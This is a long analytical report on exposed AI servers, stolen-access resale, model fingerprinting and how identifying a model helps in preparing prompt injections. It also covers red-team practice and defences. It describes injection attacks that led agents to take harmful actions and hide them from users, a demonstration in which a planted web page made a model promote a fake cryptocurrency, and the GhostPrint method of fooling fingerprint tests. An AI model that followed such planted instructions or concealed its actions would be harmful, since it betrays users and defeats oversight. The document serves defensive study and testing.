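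Honeypots may miss more careful fingerprinting. The identity questions Zenity Labs gives as examples are easy to recognise from their wording, but AdaptPrint's questions, which ask about the application's own subject, would look like ordinary use or fall into another category. The count of 446 requests is therefore a minimum. However, visitors have little reason to use a subtler method on a decoy that openly lists its models, so these records can't show how often attackers fingerprint models whose names they can't read.

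### What the lists of working servers are for

Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe a business that could use such a list. They work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, and their decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026. (They also give an average of 972 a day, which fits 36 days better than 40.)

In their account, the business has three stages:

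- Scanners find open servers, partly by using Shodan and Censys, which are search engines for machines connected to the internet.
- Other machines test each server. They try placeholder API keys, list the available models and check the quality of the answers. These tests came two to eight hours after public scanning, on average.
- A marketplace called silver.inc sells access to models from more than 30 providers at a discount of 40% to 60%, without permission from those providers. It advertises on Discord and Telegram.

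According to Cohen and Fogel, the tests came from an address that also appears in GreyNoise's report, where it accounts for 30,514 of the 80,469 sessions. GreyNoise expected the address's operator to exploit the servers later, while Cohen and Fogel concluded that the operator was selling access to them.

Resale fits the messages better, because a reseller needs to know which models will answer, and a greeting is enough to find out. However, the link between the scanner and the marketplace rests partly on both using the same block of 256 addresses at a hosting provider in the Netherlands, and different customers of a provider can have neighbouring addresses. A test purchase traced back to a scanned server would be stronger evidence.

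Similar scanning continued from the same provider's network. HoneyLabs' *What scanners are actually trying against AI infrastructure* (2026) reports 3,861 requests from that network between 5 and 27 May, all sent to find proxies that forward requests to Anthropic. The requests included no API key, probably because the sender only wanted to know whether each server would respond. The sender could be the same operator or another customer of the provider.

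By late January, 60% of the attack traffic that Cohen and Fogel recorded came from a separate campaign that looked for MCP servers, which provide tools to models. Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed connection between this campaign and silver.inc. An open MCP server may give a stranger access to files or a database, which can be worth far more than free answers from a model.

### Stolen access in Google's cases

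Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published on 2 November 2026, gives evidence from real victims of LLMjacking, which is the use of someone else's access to language models without permission. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, dealt with several cases in 2026, in industries including retail and financial services. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes the report's statement that fraudulent charges in some cases exceeded $100,000 in a single day. At some organisations the total reached $1 million before they cut off the attackers.

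The report also describes a division of labour like the one in Cohen and Fogel's account. Some groups break into companies, and others run what Google calls "LLM Mixers", which combine stolen access from many victims and resell it. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) gives the example of Jet Night, which charged about $60 a month for unlimited use. A comparable legitimate subscription would cost $100 to $250. Google infers from the price that the service could profit only by using stolen keys.

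One supplier of stolen keys to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to models in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. Jet Night announced several outages to its customers, probably because victims had noticed the theft and cancelled their keys. A reseller that loses stolen keys this way constantly needs new access, which helps explain why scanning continues.

These cases confirm that criminals resell access to models, but suggest that open servers are not the main source. Although Google says attackers look for exposed endpoints or valid API keys, most often they got in with a stolen cloud credential, such as a service account key. One group collected API keys from public code on GitHub and checked each with a request too small to set off the victim's alerts. Honeypots that imitate open servers do not record the use of stolen credentials, because the attacker sends the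 request to the vendor with a customer's key.

Attackers may also keep sending small test messages after they gain access. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* describes a May 2026 case that the security company CrowdStrike investigated. An attacker with access to a company's cloud account sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Many seemed to come from the attacker's own customers, but the attacker also sent small requests to check that the service was still working. A one-word greeting in a log could therefore come from someone looking for a server, testing a stolen key or monitoring a service they already use.

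Gateways such as LiteLLM are particularly valuable to a reseller because one gateway can hold keys for several vendors. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that Wiz, a cloud security company, found 3,074 gateways on the internet and that 294 of them accepted an example administrator key. Trying the key takes only one request, so a success rate of almost 10% makes it well worth trying. One visitor to Zenity Labs' decoys tried 40 keys, including this one.

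### How many servers are exposed

Several companies have tried to count the servers that scanners could find. Censys (2026) counted more than 294,000 internet addresses that exposed at least one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reported the figure on 23 July. In September, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reported that Mysterium VPN's researchers had found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Intruder's May article for The Hacker News described 1 million exposed services on just over 2 million hosts.

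The difference arises mainly because "exposed" can mean several things. Censys counts an address if one of the 43 tools is visible there, even if it shows only a login page. This is a reasonable measure of how many machines an attacker could reach if someone discovered a flaw in the software, but a much weaker measure of how many models a stranger could use today.

Mysterium also checked for access controls and found that only 2% of its endpoints had an HTTP authentication gate, which makes the web server ask for credentials before it returns a page. Many applications instead show a page to everyone and ask users to log in there, or require an API key only when someone requests an answer, so strangers could not necessarily use the other 98%. The share they could use probably varies widely between programs, as it did in Intruder's counts.

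Estimates of the number of exposed Ollama servers differ. CyberDesserts' *Inside the Scanners Hunting Exposed AI Infrastructure* (2026) used Shodan and Censys to estimate that 25,000 to 30,000 servers were exposed on 11 May. Intruder found only about 5,200, probably because it searched certificate records, which miss servers without one. Someone who runs Ollama at home and connects to it by IP address doesn't need a certificate.

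It is also unclear whether the servers belong mainly to hobbyists or businesses, because the answer can depend on how the networks are grouped. In SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a study of exposed Ollama servers, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet connections. When SentinelOne grouped the same data into broader types of infrastructure, telecom and residential networks made up only 32%, the same share as the largest cloud companies.

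Some of the exposed servers are honeypots. CyberDesserts set up a decoy with 13 services, and within three days Censys had catalogued six of the services and Shodan one. In August, Censys corrected a similar problem in its count of industrial control systems by removing machines that were probably not real ones, which lowered the total from about 138,000 to 134,000. The correction didn't cover AI tools, so decoys may still inflate the count of those.

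Censys's count of visible addresses rose by about 60% in nine months. This growth figure is probably more reliable than the total, because most errors would have affected both counts if Censys looked for the same 43 tools in the same way at both dates.

### Researchers and attackers send the same messages

The owner of a honeypot has to infer visitors' motives from their recorded actions. For instance, if Intruder had sent its one-word greeting to one of Zenity Labs' decoys, the greeting would have looked the same as one from a criminal.

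Zenity Labs acknowledges that researchers use the same techniques but argues that most of the activity was malicious. It cites the large volume of requests, the lack of a verified harmless purpose, and reports from several security services that had flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses as suspicious or malicious. The first two points are weak because research scanners also send many requests and often don't state their purpose. The flags are better evidence, but they are partly circular if the services flagged the addresses for scanning.

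CyberDesserts ran its own decoy for 72 hours and reached almost the opposite conclusion. It sorted the visitors into five classes and considered only one clearly malicious. Visitors in that class were looking for passwords and cloud keys and seemed to have no particular interest in AI. Seven addresses sent 75.7% of the traffic. They used the same software, named it in their requests, and worked through a list of 491 web paths. CyberDesserts thought this looked like the work of a commercial data company or a research group.

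Another visitor to the CyberDesserts decoy asked for a one-word reply about every 45 minutes, changing the name of the requested model each time. CyberDesserts attributed this to researchers or a young data company, but Zenity Labs lists nearly identical wording among the messages that operators should block. Both interpretations could be right, since different people may have sent the messages.

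Researchers also disagree about who ran the forgery campaign. GreyNoise judged that the operators were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, because they used a standard research service to confirm that the forgery had worked. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* (2026) reported the same kind of activity on its own honeypots and attributed it to attackers.

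Commercial interests may affect these judgments. GreyNoise, Pillar Security and Zenity sell products that protect against the activity they describe, and Mysterium sells a VPN. This is a reason to be careful with words such as "campaign" and "threat actor", and with forecasts of what the scanners will do next. It is less reason to doubt the counts, because Stevens saw the same question as GreyNoise, and GreyNoise and Pillar Security published addresses that other companies can look for in their records.

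The counts are also hard to compare between companies. GreyNoise and Pillar Security count sessions, while Zenity Labs counts requests, and one session may contain several requests. A decoy's location and the software it imitates affect who finds it. Adding the totals would not give an estimate of all scanning for AI servers.

For someone who runs a chat application, the most important limit of these records is that the decoys imitated servers that were open to other programs. Requiring a key would have turned away most of the visitors, who were looking for servers they could use without one. A company's chat page is less useful to a reseller because its instructions and filters interfere with general use. Google says that LLMjackers bypass such interfaces, although some petty thieves manipulate customer-service chatbots into unrelated work, such as writing code. Cohen and Fogel also list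 unprotected customer-service chatbots among the targets, but neither report says how often this happens.

The camping shop might therefore get a few visitors who want free help with their programming, and perhaps one who asks eight careful questions to identify the model before attempting a prompt injection. A decoy Ollama server elsewhere on the internet would not record these visits, so the shop would have to look for them in its own chat log.

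## What identifying the model adds to an attack and to a red-team test

A visitor who asks the camping shop's assistant eight questions to identify its model presumably expects the answer to help with an attack. Pasquini and colleagues explain how it could. Finding a prompt injection that works usually takes many attempts, and each failure on the shop's own assistant may leave a trace in the chat log or count against a message limit. An attacker who knows the model can make those attempts elsewhere. If the model is open, they can download it and use its weights to search for effective text. If it is proprietary, they can buy access to the same model from its vendor, which usually allows far more messages than a shop's chat window.

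Results from a public competition give an idea of how many attempts an attacker could save by identifying the model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8.5% of attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, or about one in 12, and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, or one in 200. Two hundred failed injections would be hard to miss in a small shop's chat log, but eight odd questions to identify the model and one or two prepared attacks might pass unnoticed.

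### One simulated attack in two stages

Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated the idea on HuggingChat, an open-source chat program that can search the web. They installed it on their own machines with Phi-3-mini-128k-instruct, a small open model from Microsoft, and gave it a random system prompt from their test set.

The researchers first sent LLMmap's eight probes through the chat page, and the tool ranked the correct model first. They then used a program from an earlier study to tailor a prompt injection to a local copy of that model, and placed the injection in a simulated web page on a subject the victim was likely to search for. When the chat program retrieved the page, the model followed the planted instruction and promoted an invented cryptocurrency. The attacker had contacted the chat program only to fingerprint it and to deliver the finished attack.

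The demonstration shows that the two stages can be combined in one attack. LLMmap worked through a real chat interface, and an injection prepared on a bare copy of the model still worked when the model had a system prompt the attacker had not seen. But a single success doesn't show how often the attack would work. The researchers also made sure the program would retrieve their page, which a real attacker would have to arrange through a search engine.

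More importantly, the demonstration didn't include an ordinary injection for comparison. A small model from 2024 might have followed one of those too, in which case the first stage was unnecessary. For that comparison, Pasquini and colleagues refer to the earlier study. The benefit of identifying the model can be written roughly as

$$\text{gain} = a\,(m - t)$$

Here *a* is the chance of naming the right model, *m* is how often an attack prepared on the same model succeeds against the target, and *t* is how often an attack prepared on a different model succeeds. If attacks transfer well between models, *t* is close to *m* and identifying the model adds little.

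### Strings that work only within a family

Hofer and colleagues measured transfer from one small open model, Qwen3-4B. They used its weights to find strings of mostly meaningless text that made an agent obey a planted instruction. Some strings were for a single task, and others were meant to work on many tasks. The researchers then tried them, unchanged, on seven other models:

| Model attacked | Single-task strings | Strings for many tasks |
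|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used for preparation) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Under 2% |

The first row is high partly because the researchers included only strings that had already worked on Qwen3-4B. The strings kept much of their effect on larger Qwen models but lost nearly all of it outside the family. An attacker using such strings therefore gains a lot from knowing the model's family, even without the exact version. Several available tools suit this purpose because they recognise families more reliably than versions.

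Identifying GPT-5 would help an attacker less than the last row may suggest, because GPT-5 also resists attacks prepared on GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues tested this with a second method that doesn't need the target's weights, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites an injection in readable language and another scores the results. At best, this method succeeded in 4.7% of trials on GPT-5, compared with under 1% for the strings from open models. If the attacker identifies the model correctly 80% of the time, the chance of success per trial rises by about three percentage points.

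Even that figure mixes two effects, because the rewriting method was also better in general. On Qwen3-4B, it reached 45.2%, while the strings for many tasks reached only 24.1%. Hofer and colleagues did not test whether the readable injections transfer from one model to another, so their results show poor transfer only for the strings. They also used a single source model, and strings prepared on several models at once might transfer better.

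A low success rate per trial matters less to an attacker who can practise in private. After four separate attempts at preparation, the rewriting method had succeeded at least once on 30% of the combinations of user task and attacker's goal tested on GPT-5. An attacker who knows which model the target uses can make repeated attempts like these by accessing that model through its vendor.

The weights may be less useful than Pasquini and colleagues suggest. The program that produced the strings used the weights to calculate which changes looked promising, but random changes worked about as well. Most published attacks don't require weights. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 papers on prompt injection attacks and found that 28 assumed the attacker could not see inside the model. Many of those attacks still need a model to practise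 on, and the target's own model is the obvious choice.

### Attacks written by people

Dziemian and colleagues describe a three-week competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in the emails, web pages and files that agents read. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action, hide this from the user, or in most cases both. The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on the 13 competition models and two others.

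Attacks that had beaten a robust model transferred well to other models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks rarely transferred from weak models to robust ones. Those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5, although they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models.

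These figures need a baseline, because even on the model it had originally beaten, an attack often failed the second time. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the repeats worked. The value of identification therefore depends on the target:

- If the target is Opus 4.5, an attack prepared on it works at least 50% of the time, and one prepared on GPT-5 or Grok 4 at most 5%. With 80% accurate identification, the gain is at least 36 percentage points.
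- If the target is one of the weaker models, an attack prepared on Opus 4.5 works about as often as one prepared on the target itself. The attacker gains almost nothing from knowing the name.

An attacker who can't identify the target could therefore prepare on the most robust model available and expect the result to work on most others. That takes more effort, since each success on Opus 4.5 took about 200 attempts, but the attacker would make none of those attempts on the target. Forty-four attacks is a small sample, though, and participants could adapt an attack from one model to another during the competition, which may have made transfer look easier than it is.

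The organisers replaced the models' names with random ones, so the participants didn't know which model they were attacking. They still beat all 13 models. But they had immediate feedback and no reason to fear detection, unlike an attacker on a live website.

An earlier competition also suggests that attackers could often succeed without knowing which model they are attacking. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in March and April 2025. The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. One attempt made the models break their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and after 10 to 100 attempts most models had broken them in nearly every scenario. These results include two models that had not been in the competition. Sending LLMmap's eight probes to one of those models would have taken about as many messages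 as a stock attack might have needed.

### Newer models and newer attacks

Stock attacks have since become less dependable. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that a fixed attack failed completely against two versions of GPT-5.6. In the same study, language models trained to write injections against particular targets also succeeded against models they had not practised on. They carried over skill at writing attacks rather than a finished attack, so an attacker still needs to try several on the new target or on a copy of it.

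Other attacks from 2026 transfer without such practice:

- *NameTrap* (2026) assumes that the attacker doesn't know which model a programming agent uses. It tested misleading variable names that lead the agent to write insecure code. Names prepared with one model worked at least once on a different model in 171 of 261 combinations (66%). In 68 combinations they worked better than on the original model.
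- *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tested harmful instructions spread across "skills", which are packages of instructions that an agent loads for a task. Overall success on other models ranged from 79% to 97%.
- *SEAL* (2026) tested harmful instructions placed in an agent's tools. One version, prepared on small open models, remained effective on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. A second version transferred less well.

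These percentages aren't comparable, because *NameTrap* counts a combination as a success if the attack worked even once, while *Hiding in Plain Sight* tested only cases that had passed a screening on the original model. Researchers who present a new attack also have a reason to emphasise that it transfers. Still, SEAL's result contradicts any general claim that attacks developed on small open models fail on the leading models.

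Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, offer an explanation that fits both kinds of result. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety training, and found that transfer depended on how strongly a jailbreak worked on the first model and how similarly the two models represented text internally. By this account, Hofer and colleagues' strings worked on other Qwen models because those models are similar to the first, and attacks on Opus 4.5 transferred widely because they were strong. Prompt injections may not follow exactly the same pattern.

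Angell and colleagues also found a partial substitute for identifying the model. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, and jailbreaks prepared on the imitation then transferred better to the original. An attacker could do this without knowing which model the target is, but would need to collect many answers from it.

Other facts about an application may matter as much as its model. Participants in the competition on indirect injections could see the agent's conversation and the exact action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues note that a real attacker would need separate reconnaissance to learn such details, including tool names. Hofer and colleagues also assumed an attacker who knew the agent's tools and prompt format. Their readable injections for many tasks failed completely on GPT-5 in travel booking, which they had left out of the preparation.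 At the camping shop, the tool names and the format of an order number could therefore help an attacker more than the name of the model.

### How a red team uses the same information

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before someone else does. The owner can usually tell the team which model the system runs, so fingerprinting mainly shows what an outsider could learn.

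MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, gives red teams a common vocabulary for this work. It groups techniques by the attacker's purpose. "Reconnaissance" covers gathering information to plan an attack, for example by searching the victim's website or scanning its servers. "Discovery" covers learning about the AI system and its surroundings, including which family a model belongs to. A tester who finds the plugin's name in the camping shop's page code would record it under Reconnaissance, and a successful LLMmap result under Discovery.

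OWASP's 2025 guide to red-teaming generative AI divides a test into four parts, covering the model, its implementation, the surrounding infrastructure and the behavior of the running system. Identifying the model helps most with the first part. For the other three, the team needs to know about the system prompt and filters, the tools and their permissions, and how the application displays its output, which determines whether the image and link tests apply.

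Knowing the model helps a team choose attacks that might work. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, injections written as urgent orders from an administrator often succeeded on Qwen3-4B but mostly failed on GPT-5. GPT-5 was more likely to follow instructions that looked like a normal part of the document it was reading. A team that tried only the urgent orders on GPT-5 could wrongly report that the application was safe.

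Fingerprinting can also check a supplier's claim about its model. The camping shop's owner may know only what the plugin company has told her about the model. If LLMmap identifies a different one, she has a reason to question the company. A matching result is weaker evidence, because *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) shows that a supplier can train a cheaper model to imitate another's fingerprint.

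Finally, the team should record the exact model version so that others can repeat the test. When Dziemian and colleagues ran the same attacks on two generations of one model, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. Settings can also affect the results. Kimi K2 followed 30% of the attacks when it reasoned before answering and 35% when it did not. The record should therefore include the date, version, reasoning setting, system prompt and available tools.

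It should also say how many times the team tried each attack. Suppose an attack works half the time and the shop then changes its instructions. If the change had no effect, a single retest would still fail half the time, but five retests in a row would all fail only 3% of the time. For an attack that works 5% of the time, the team would need 59 consecutive failures to bring that chance just below 5%. Retesting a resistant model can therefore take many attempts, and a single failed retest is very weak evidence that the change worked.

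### AIMap as an inventory

A company also has to know which AI systems it has exposed before anyone can test them. An employee may have started a model server for an experiment and forgotten about it. AIMap, the scanner discussed earlier, is mainly useful for finding such machines. Bishop Fox's *Introducing AIMap* explains the security company released the tool so that organisations could see their exposed systems as an attacker would.

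AIMap starts with 32 preset searches of Shodan's records, then contacts each machine it finds. It lists the software, the available models and tools, any exposed system prompt and whether the server requires authentication. It then gives each machine a risk score from 0 to 10, which rises further for dangerous combinations, such as a server that lets strangers run code without logging in.

Aashiq Ramachandran, who created AIMap, told Help Net Security that the tool separates servers that anyone can reach from those that anyone can use. A company with 40 reachable servers, three of which answer without a key, should start with those three. The other 37 may still need attention if someone finds a flaw in their software.

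The division isn't fully reliable. When Help Net Security described the tool in May 2026, AIMap could not detect when a server required a key at one address but not at another, so it could classify a partly open server as protected. If one of the four programs that the scanner could not tell apart had a flaw, a company would also have to manually check its machines that ran any of the four.

AIMap also does a different job from LLMmap. It would probably not find the camping shop's assistant, because visitors reach that model only through the shop's chat page.

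### Permission to test

Pasquini and colleagues write that anyone who uses LLMmap must have explicit permission from the application's owner. This condition applies to fingerprinting even if no attack follows. They warn that probing without authorisation could violate privacy policies or confidentiality agreements. They also followed the vendors' terms when they sent questions to proprietary models.

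Bishop Fox also says it does not endorse using AIMap on systems that the user neither owns nor has permission to test. The software enforces this only in part, by asking the user to confirm the target before an active attack but not before discovery, which only reads information. A scan in the company's demonstration found nearly 2,000 live systems in 50 countries, so the company apparently doesn't think discovery requires each owner's consent. Users remain responsible for complying with laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR.

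The owner's permission may not cover every system a test reaches. The camping shop can allow a tester to question its assistant, but the messages may pass through the plugin company's servers to the model vendor. A careful tester would agree in writing on which systems are included, how many messages to send and what to do with any customer data that appears. The tester would also use invented orders, so that a successful attack doesn't expose a real customer's address.

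The organisers of public competitions settle many of these questions in advance by supplying the targets and setting the rules. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Gray Swan, the company behind both competitions, repeated the one on indirect injections several times between late 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a three-week bug bounty that pays participants for successful injections against agents in the harnesses that companies use in production.

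## Attempts to hide the model and to detect probing

Knowing a model's name helps an attacker most when the model is hard to attack, so some operators have a reason to hide it. They can disguise the model's answers, or restrict who can query it and watch for suspicious queries. Restricting access is more reliable than disguising answers, but the camping shop can't restrict access very far without turning customers away.

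### Replacing the most revealing answers

Pasquini and colleagues tested a defence against their own tool, LLMmap, assuming that the operator knew which questions it asks. An attacker could get around a ban on those exact questions by rewording them, so the defence checked the model's answers instead. It flagged any answer that contained part of the model's name, the vendor's name or a standard refusal phrase. The application then returned either a fixed refusal or an answer to the same question from another model, chosen at random from those in the study.

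Replacing the model's answer with a fixed sentence or with another model's answer reduced LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. Another model's answer worked better because it gave the classifier false evidence, while the fixed sentence only withheld evidence.

Accuracy fell more than one might expect, since only three of the eight probes directly ask about the model's identity or make a dangerous request. Those three are among the most informative, and the classifier also treated the replacement answers as genuine. An attacker who knows about the defence can avoid the affected questions. When Pasquini and colleagues replaced those questions with other kinds, accuracy returned to about its original level.

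The defence also makes the application less useful. If the shop used a Google model, the filter would replace an answer that recommended Google Maps for finding a campsite. A randomly chosen substitute might comply with a dangerous request that the shop's own model had refused. To protect against the probes about public controversies, the operator would have to suppress the considered answers that vendors train their models to give.

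### Thirty ordinary prompts

LLMmap can identify models using ordinary questions. Pasquini and colleagues drew three sets of 30 prompts at random from a collection of 52,000 everyday instructions. The prompts included a request for a film recommendation and a question about what a family should buy before a camping trip. With enough of these prompts, LLMmap reached about 90% accuracy.

If an attacker's prompts resemble customers' questions closely enough, a filter can't separate the two. A camping shop, for example, could hardly block a question about a camping trip. An attacker can also draw a new set of prompts for each target and retrain the fingerprinting classifier on them, so the operator has no fixed list of prompts to look for.

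Pasquini and colleagues conclude from this that fingerprinting is probably unavoidable. Operating systems differ in small details, such as the order of certain fields in a packet, that vendors could standardise without making the systems less useful. But people use a language model for its answers, and if every answer contains some evidence of which model wrote it, the operator can remove that evidence only by changing the answers.

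This argument is about hiding a model completely while keeping it just as useful, and it doesn't rule out making identification require more messages or become less certain. LLMmap needed only three specialised probes to reach 90% accuracy, and an operator who forces attackers to use ordinary prompts instead may make them send up to ten times as many messages. Identification can also become less certain without any deliberate defence. In *AdaptPrint*'s test with long system prompts, LLMmap's accuracy fell to 36.6%.

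### A fingerprint can change while usefulness stays the same

The argument also assumes that a model's fingerprint and its useful behavior are inseparable. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* gives strong evidence against this. It describes GhostPrint, a method a dishonest provider could use to pass off a small model as a larger one. The provider fine-tunes the small model on the larger model's answers to the kinds of questions used for fingerprinting.

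The researchers tried this on three pairs of models, each from one family:

| Small model and the model it imitated | Accepted by LLMmap before | Accepted after | Genuine large model accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1, 2B as 7B | 12% | 95% | 92% |
| Qwen2, 1.5B as 7B | 4% | 76% | 81% |
| Phi-3, mini as medium | 6% | 80% | 91% |

The training did not much change the small models' performance on other tasks. The imitation Gemma solved 8.7% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 10.7% before the training and 49.6% for the large model. LLMmap therefore treated two models as the same even though one was far more capable.

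The paper explains why this is possible with a simplified calculation for one layer of a model. *W* is a matrix of weights in the large model, *W′* is the corresponding matrix in the small one, and *R* is the difference *W* − *W′*. Fine-tuning adds a correction *AB*, which can change the output in at most *r* independent directions. *C* is a matrix in the fingerprinting classifier. With the best possible correction, the largest difference that the classifier can still detect is

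$$\min_{A,B}\ \max_{\lVert x\rVert=1}\lVert C^\top(Wx-(W'+AB)x)\rVert=\sigma_{r+1}(C^\top R)$$

Here σ<sub>r+1</sub> is the (*r* + 1)-th largest singular value, the largest difference left after the correction removes the *r* largest ones. If the classifier responds to no more than *r* directions, this value is zero, even though the two models still differ in other ways. The provider therefore only has to match what a particular test measures. A real model has many layers, so the formula illustrates the idea but doesn't predict how often an imitation will succeed.

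Some other tests were harder to fool. *Model Equality Testing*, which compares large samples of answers statistically, accepted the three imitations only 23% to 60% of the time. Two of the small models had already passed it 33% and 43% of the time without any training. GhostPrint also failed against LLMmap when the two models came from different families, with acceptance rates of 0% and 6%.

An operator who only wants to hide a model has an easier task than GhostPrint's dishonest provider, who must pass a small model off as a chosen target. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) distinguishes between disguises that can produce any wrong identification and those that must produce a chosen one. When GhostPrint failed across model families, LLMmap did not accept the small model as the target, but it may still have misidentified it as another model.

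Fine-tuning a model for another purpose does not reliably hide its identity either. *AdaptPrint* tested two fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one for reasoning and one for medicine, each under six sampling settings. It identified the original Llama model in eight of the 12 cases.

### Rewriting the answers

A camping shop that rents its model from a vendor usually can't train it to imitate another, but it can have a second model rewrite every answer. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, tested this on nine small open models. LLMmap had identified each one in at least 18 of 20 attempts. The researchers chose the rewriting model at random each time from the other eight and tried seven sets of rewriting instructions.

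LLMmap's accuracy fell to between 24% and 47%, depending on the instructions. With the set that lowered accuracy most, it predicted the true model 24.4% of the time, the rewriting model 17.2% and some other model 58.4%.

The rewritten answers stayed close in meaning to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.97. That is a weak guarantee for a shop, because changing a 30-day returns period to 14 days might barely affect the score. One set of instructions told the rewriting model to replace identifying details with plausible but misleading ones. The researchers acknowledge that rewriting loses the original wording, which matters for code or a legal notice. Each answer also needs a second model call, so customers wait longer.

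Repeating the test can partly defeat the defence. If an attacker sends the eight probes 20 times (160 messages), LLMmap would identify the true model about five times at 24.4% accuracy. Rewriting would make it misidentify the true model as each of the eight possible rewriting models less than once on average. The true model would therefore probably be the most frequent result, unless LLMmap's other mistakes favoured one particular model.

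Unlike the answer filter, rewriting still worked when the questions changed. The researchers tried the three questions that their reinforcement-learning program had chosen, and between five and 15 of the 20 attempts on each model failed. They report no test with a classifier trained on rewritten answers. An attacker could create that training data by collecting answers from known models and having several other models rewrite them. LLMmap already learns to tolerate different system prompts in a similar way, so the 24% may not hold against an attacker who expects rewriting.

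*AttnDiff* (2026) found a much smaller effect. It compared LLMmap's signature for CodeLlama-7B with that of the model's parent, then had a mathematics model rewrite CodeLlama's answers. The similarity between the signatures fell only from 0.954 to about 0.95. For another model it fell from 0.923 to between 0.885 and 0.893. These results are consistent with the Oak Ridge ones, because even a small shift can change which signature in a database is nearest. The mathematics model may also have been a poor rewriter. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* notes that developers can train a rewriting model directly against a classifier, which could produce a better one.

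Rewriting the questions a model receives seems to do little to hide the model. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) introduced ZeroPrint, a tool that measures how much a model's answers change when the question changes slightly. Its developers had small models paraphrase each question before the target received it and, separately, added random noise to the target's logits. The fingerprints stayed highly similar in both tests.

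### Routing and false identities

An application can also send different messages to different models. If the shop chose between two models at random for each message, all eight of LLMmap's answers would come from the same model only once in 128 tests:

$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^8=\tfrac{1}{128}$$

A classifier trained on single models might do badly on such a mixture, although an attacker could send each probe several times and sort the answers into groups. Random routing would also make a correct identification less useful, because an attack prepared on one model might fail whenever the other model received it. However, the shop would have to test both models, and a customer might get inconsistent answers in one conversation.

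Services more often choose a model based on the question. *AdaptPrint* did not test against such routing, but it expects its two related questions to reach the same model when the router chooses by topic.

The GhostPrint researchers tested a form of dishonest routing. A small network learned to recognise known fingerprinting questions and sent them to the genuine large model, while a cheap model answered everything else. LLMmap accepted the service as the large model in 35% of trials for Gemma and 70% for Qwen and Phi. The routing did not affect a test based on ordinary chat questions, which the network had not flagged. Routing that depends on recognising probes therefore has the same weakness as Pasquini and colleagues' answer filter.

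The easiest disguise is a misleading persona, in which the system prompt gives the model a false name or maker. This defeats simple banner grabbing but has much less effect on methods that rely on other behavior, such as Zhao and colleagues' AgentTrace. Giving the assistant an ordinary brand name does no harm, but a false claim about the vendor also deceives customers. Any disguise fails if an error message reveals the vendor's name.

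The tests of these defences differ too much to rank them, but most of them tried only some of the ways an opponent could respond:

| Defence | Result with LLMmap | Cost to usefulness | Response by the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace revealing answers | Accuracy fell by more than half | Refusals and some harmless answers disappear | New questions restored accuracy |
| Rewrite every answer | From at least 90% to 24–47% | Exact wording lost, extra delay | New questions also did badly; no retrained classifier reported |
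| Train a small model to imitate its larger relative | False acceptance rose from 4–12% to 76–95% | Little change from the original small model | Other tests caught the imitation more often |
| Route known probes to the genuine model | False acceptance rose from 4–12% to 35–70% | None for the small model | Ordinary chat questions avoided it |

### Keeping strangers away from the model server

Disguising a model doesn't stop people from using it. Anyone can still send queries, at the owner's expense, to an open server that reports a false model name, so the owner needs to control who can reach it.

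Default settings often cause the exposure. Zenity Labs reports that Ollama has no built-in authentication. It normally accepts connections only from its own machine, but owners often change that setting. LiteLLM accepts connections from any network by default, and the owner has to set up authentication. OpenClaw turns authentication on and outside connections off by default, but Zenity Labs has seen installations whose owners had overridden these settings.

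Each control stops a different part of the activity that honeypots recorded:

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Accept connections only from a private network | Greetings and requests for the model list from internet scanners | Access from other machines inside the network |
| Require a key for both the model list and the chat function | Free use and inspection by strangers | Stolen keys |
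| Replace default keys | Visitors who try a list of common keys | Keys that someone has leaked |
| Limit how often each address can send messages | Thousands of repeated greetings | Short tests and visitors who change address |
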